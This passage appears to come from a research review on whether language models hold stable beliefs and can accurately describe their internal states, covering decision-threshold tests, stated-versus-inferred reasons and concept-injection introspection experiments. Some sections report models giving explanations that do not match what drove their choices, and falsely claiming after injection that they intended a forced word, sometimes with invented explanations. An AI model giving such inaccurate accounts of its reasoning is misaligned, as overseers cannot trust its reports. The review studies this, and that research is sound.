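*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) provides further evidence that advanced models are consistent. It reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question many times. Models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did, so results from them may not apply to ordinary models.

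### Three forms of the same instruction

Twelve of the 13 decision prompts specified when to say yes. Four gave a probability threshold, four gave the relative costs of errors, and four offered a bet. For kidney disease, one matching set was:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm.
- Accepting the bet gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

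Let p be the probability of disease. With the stated costs, screening risks a false alarm and has an expected cost of 1 − p, while not screening risks a miss and has an expected cost of 2p. Screening is better if 1 − p < 2p, which means p > 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive if p > 1/3. In general, if a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, or the bet pays r to 1, the threshold is

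t = 1 / (r + 1).

Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that follows instructions should therefore give the same answer in all three forms, unless it is risk-averse and bets only at better odds.

For a harder test of prediction, the researchers fitted the equation on two of the forms, with α and β now shared between prompts, and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, and then changed form and domain together. When they inferred z from other decisions, predictions for the most capable models remained very good, with AUCs close to 1, but weaker models' decisions became much harder to predict. This transfer is stronger evidence than the original fit, because an equation that captured only patterns specific to particular prompts would fail on a new form.

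The results also suggest another way to read Pal and colleagues' bets. Suppose a model gives an event 60 per cent but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1, which has an expected gain of 0.8 points. If the model accepts such bets whenever it gives an event 70 per cent or more, a single belief can still explain its choices, and its only error is setting the threshold for betting too high. Weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets than for the other two forms, but these differences largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Nobody has refitted Pal and colleagues' data in this way, and some of the contrast with their results may come from newer models or easier bets.

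The same prompts bear on Friedman and Duede's distinction between belief and acceptance, because they change the stakes while the evidence stays the same. If a model accepted that a patient was ill because the stakes of missing the illness were high, its estimate would rise with those stakes, and it would screen patients well below the instructed threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds followed the instructions more closely than those of the weaker models. This fits belief better than acceptance, although the stakes were only numbers in a prompt.

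### Does the belief belong to the model or the conversation?

A model that reasons before answering can reach different estimates in different runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. The models then continued each piece five times, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

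Answers given after different pieces of reasoning predicted each other, but usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning. So the model has general leanings about a case, but part of its estimate depends on the particular conversation. This variation may also explain some of the extra information that Yamin and colleagues found in decisions. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so the model may have reached an estimate of 25 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other.

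### What these tests leave out

Both studies deal with a single yes-or-no fact and a choice that depends on it, but most tasks people give models aren't like this. An agent that spends hours on a programming task treats many things as true at once and acts on them in combination, and no single number could summarise them. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts also ask about the same fact in similar ways, which makes it less surprising that one number predicts the answers.

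The tests don't reveal the mechanism either. Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to give its reasoning first, so it may often have written down an estimate, compared it with the threshold and answered accordingly. The number connecting its answers would then come from text the model writes anew in each run, and the model might have no lasting state that represents it. An interpretationist could still call this a belief. On the representational view, researchers would have to find a state inside the network and show that changing it shifts the stated probability, the screening decision and the bet together. In the gambling study with Gemma 3 4B, steering hardly changed the wagers.

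## Describing its own internal states

Researchers cannot simply rely on a model to report what is going on inside it. People have written at length about thinking, hesitating and changing their minds, and a model trained on that text can describe such states convincingly whether or not it has them. Even a correct description may not depend on the state it describes. For example, a model can call itself "a transformer-based language model" just because training taught it the phrase.

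Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four conditions for counting a self-description as introspection. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description inside the network, which excludes cases where the model infers its state from text it has already written. Finally, the description must come from an internal representation of the state, not directly from the state itself.

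The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence on it. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may start with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the steering then makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the network may have registered nothing about that state beforehand.

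### Comparing a model with its near twin

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models introspect when they judge if a sentence is grammatical. They asked whether a model's judgments predict its own sentence probabilities better than they predict a similar model's, because a model's judgments and probabilities may agree only because both reflect English.

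They tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each minimal pair, S₁ and S₂, the direct preference was the difference between the sentences' log probabilities. The asked preference came from having the model choose sentence 1 or 2, in both orders:

asked = ½ [log P("1" | S₁ first) − log P("2" | S₁ first) + log P("2" | S₂ first) − log P("1" | S₂ first)]

They then correlated model A's asked preferences with the direct preferences of every model B, including A itself. Suppose the correlation is 0.20 with A's own probabilities and 0.10 with those of an unrelated model (invented numbers). The difference could arise without self-knowledge, because A resembles itself more than it resembles the other model. If the correlation is also 0.20 with a copy of A trained from a different random seed, A's answers reveal nothing specific to A.

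Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models predicted. On the 294 pairs they analysed, the correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words. The models evidently understood the questions about grammar, since all of them scored above chance. Those with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when their probabilities were measured directly.

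The comparison between the most similar models is the weakest part of the study. Only the OLMo 2 family had copies trained from different seeds, and these were base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which may respond poorly to questions. Any advantage would also be small between models this similar. If two models' direct preferences correlate at 0.99, a third set of scores can have correlations with them that differ by at most about 0.14.

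In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had reached a more positive conclusion. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same facts about that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, and that the ability appeared strongly only after fine-tuning.

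The ability was also narrow. The models failed to predict some properties of longer answers and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer in a single pass through the network, which would work only for short answers. Lindsey calls this kind of ability self-modelling, because it concerns what a model would do rather than the state it is in.

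### The stated reason and the inferred one

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reason a model gave for a choice with the one that best explained its behaviour. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model replied with its choice and the attribute it said had mattered most, for example "A. Safety."

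Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to each model's choices in 400 problems and tested it on 100 others:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here d_f is A's advantage over B on attribute f, in levels, and β_f is that attribute's weight in the model's choices. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 1.5 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety, and that β₀ is zero. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 and −2.4. The sum is −0.9, so the equation predicts that the model will choose B with a probability of about 71 per cent, because of B's advantage on safety.

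It predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the stated attribute matched the inferred one only 61.0 per cent of the time. Averaging the published results over the three themes (drugs, policy and software) gives these percentages:

| Model | Choice predicted, non-thinking | Choice predicted, thinking | Reason matched, non-thinking | Reason matched, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
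| GPT-5-nano | 82.6 | 80.2 | 47.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4 | 81.5 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 43.6 |

In three of the four models, reasons matched better when the model could reason first. Ministral's reasons matched worse, but its thinking version is a separate checkpoint whose choices were also harder to predict.

The 61 per cent match between stated and inferred reasons understates their agreement. When the equation predicted the wrong choice, its inferred reason favoured the option that the model had rejected. The stated reason could match it only if the model had named an attribute that counted against its choice. If that never happened, the match among correctly predicted choices was 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76 per cent. Close calls also account for some of the disagreement. The stated and inferred reasons differed in 42 per cent of cases where the top two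 attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11 per cent where the top attribute was clearest.

Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated attribute differed from the inferred one, and removed one attribute at a time to see which mattered more. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0 per cent. The models' explanations therefore often named an attribute that affected the choice, though less than another attribute did.

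Lindsey describes a more encouraging result from Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated attribute weights. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Here the researchers had set the weights themselves, so they knew much better what the right answer was.

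### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, applied the same idea to hidden states. For each of 50 words, he recorded Claude's hidden state after a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added one of the vectors to its hidden state while it answered.

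Another Claude model judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model correctly named the concept, having reported an injected thought before mentioning it. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model could infer the injection from its own words. In one such case, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

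| Models | Successes with injection | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% at the best layer and strength | 0 in 100 trials |
| Other released Claude models | lower | essentially none |
| Variants trained to avoid refusals | varied | sometimes many |
| Base models | no better than the false-alarm rate | fairly many |

A "yes" from a model with rates like those of Opus 4.1 is much better evidence than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model reports 20 per cent of the injections and gives false alarms in 1 per cent of the other trials. (Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.) A "yes" is then right 95 per cent of the time, while a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 45 per cent.

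To check whether steering simply makes a model say "yes" more often, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1's "yes" answers did not increase. The prompt still matters a lot. When it didn't mention injection and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up an explanation. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier hidden states, but its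 claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. They named the right concept at most 13.9 and 12.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

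When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the wrong guesses and the injected concept, though there should have been one if the models had partial access to it. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but do not reliably detect what it is.

Two further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers steered Qwen only until the end of the prompt, it reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Much of the correct naming may therefore come from steering that gradually pushes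 the model towards the word, as in the example of "love".

The evidence for detection of injected thoughts also has limits. At many layers, Qwen's responses were as likely to report an injection in another model as in Qwen itself. Even at a layer where the responses distinguished the two, 29 per cent of responses stated that Qwen felt as though it had hands. Detection rates at such layers were higher than 29 per cent, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the result.

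Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no answers by asking models which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed. A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose the right sentence, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) notes that models kept some ability in this harder test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarizes a different objection from Singh and colleagues, that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Models may be detecting anomalies of any kind without representing them as facts about themselves.

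*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. For self-descriptions to be used as evidence, the model must identify the state, not just detect a change, and the models in these tests seldom identified it.

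A model can also fail to report an injection because information in its middle layers doesn't reach its output. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald converted the hidden states at middle layers into word probabilities. The odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also found that the signal weakened at the final layer. They had stopped injecting the concept before the model answered, but the network still carried information about which concept it was. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as such.

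### Which representations a model can put into words

These results raise the question of which hidden states a model can describe at all. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to a hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t would alter the final hidden state at the same token and later ones, then averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

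J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix to get one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Averaging over many contexts separates a general readiness to say a word from a state's effect in one sentence. The "J-space" consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

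They then split the hidden-state vectors for particular concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When the model had to think of a sport or a country and name it, replacing the J-space part with another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5 per cent, although the researchers made both changes the same size.

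The method selects directions by their effect on words, which accounts for some of this difference, so the results for unspoken reasoning are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 questions that required such an intermediate step, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant J-space content fixed.

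The lens may also explain some false reports. When Gurnee and colleagues made the model claim that it had detected an injected thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed "elephant" in the hidden states while the model was still reading the prompt. So a model that falsely reports an injection can still correctly report a word its network already represents. This may not apply to Qwen's reports of "apple", since Lederman and Mahowald found almost no trace of the word at any layer when nothing was injected, though they used a simpler lens.

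Models can also change some of these states when told to. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to, so a model's claim that it had stopped thinking about aquariums would often be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with their lens. Lindsey points out that this control may not require introspection, because the instruction could make the network attend more to the word.

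Much of a model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it evidently used information about the language that the swap hadn't changed.

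In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of roughly equal width. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the J-space until the researchers asked how long a line was. A question can therefore bring information into the part of the network's activity that a model can report, and the answer may describe a state that wasn't there before the question. A model may also be using information that it doesn't mention.

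The boundary of the J-space is approximate because the standard lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Some states may seem impossible to report only because no single token names them. The paper received some outside scrutiny while Anthropic was preparing it. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of conscious access in the brain inspired the paper, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

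Anthropic lists correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space. If the same is true of open-weight models, the preferences that shape a model's sentences may never reach the states it can describe, which could explain why Song and colleagues found no introspection about grammar. Researchers could test this by applying the lens while those models judge minimal pairs and checking whether the same representations determine both the models' answers and the sentence probabilities.
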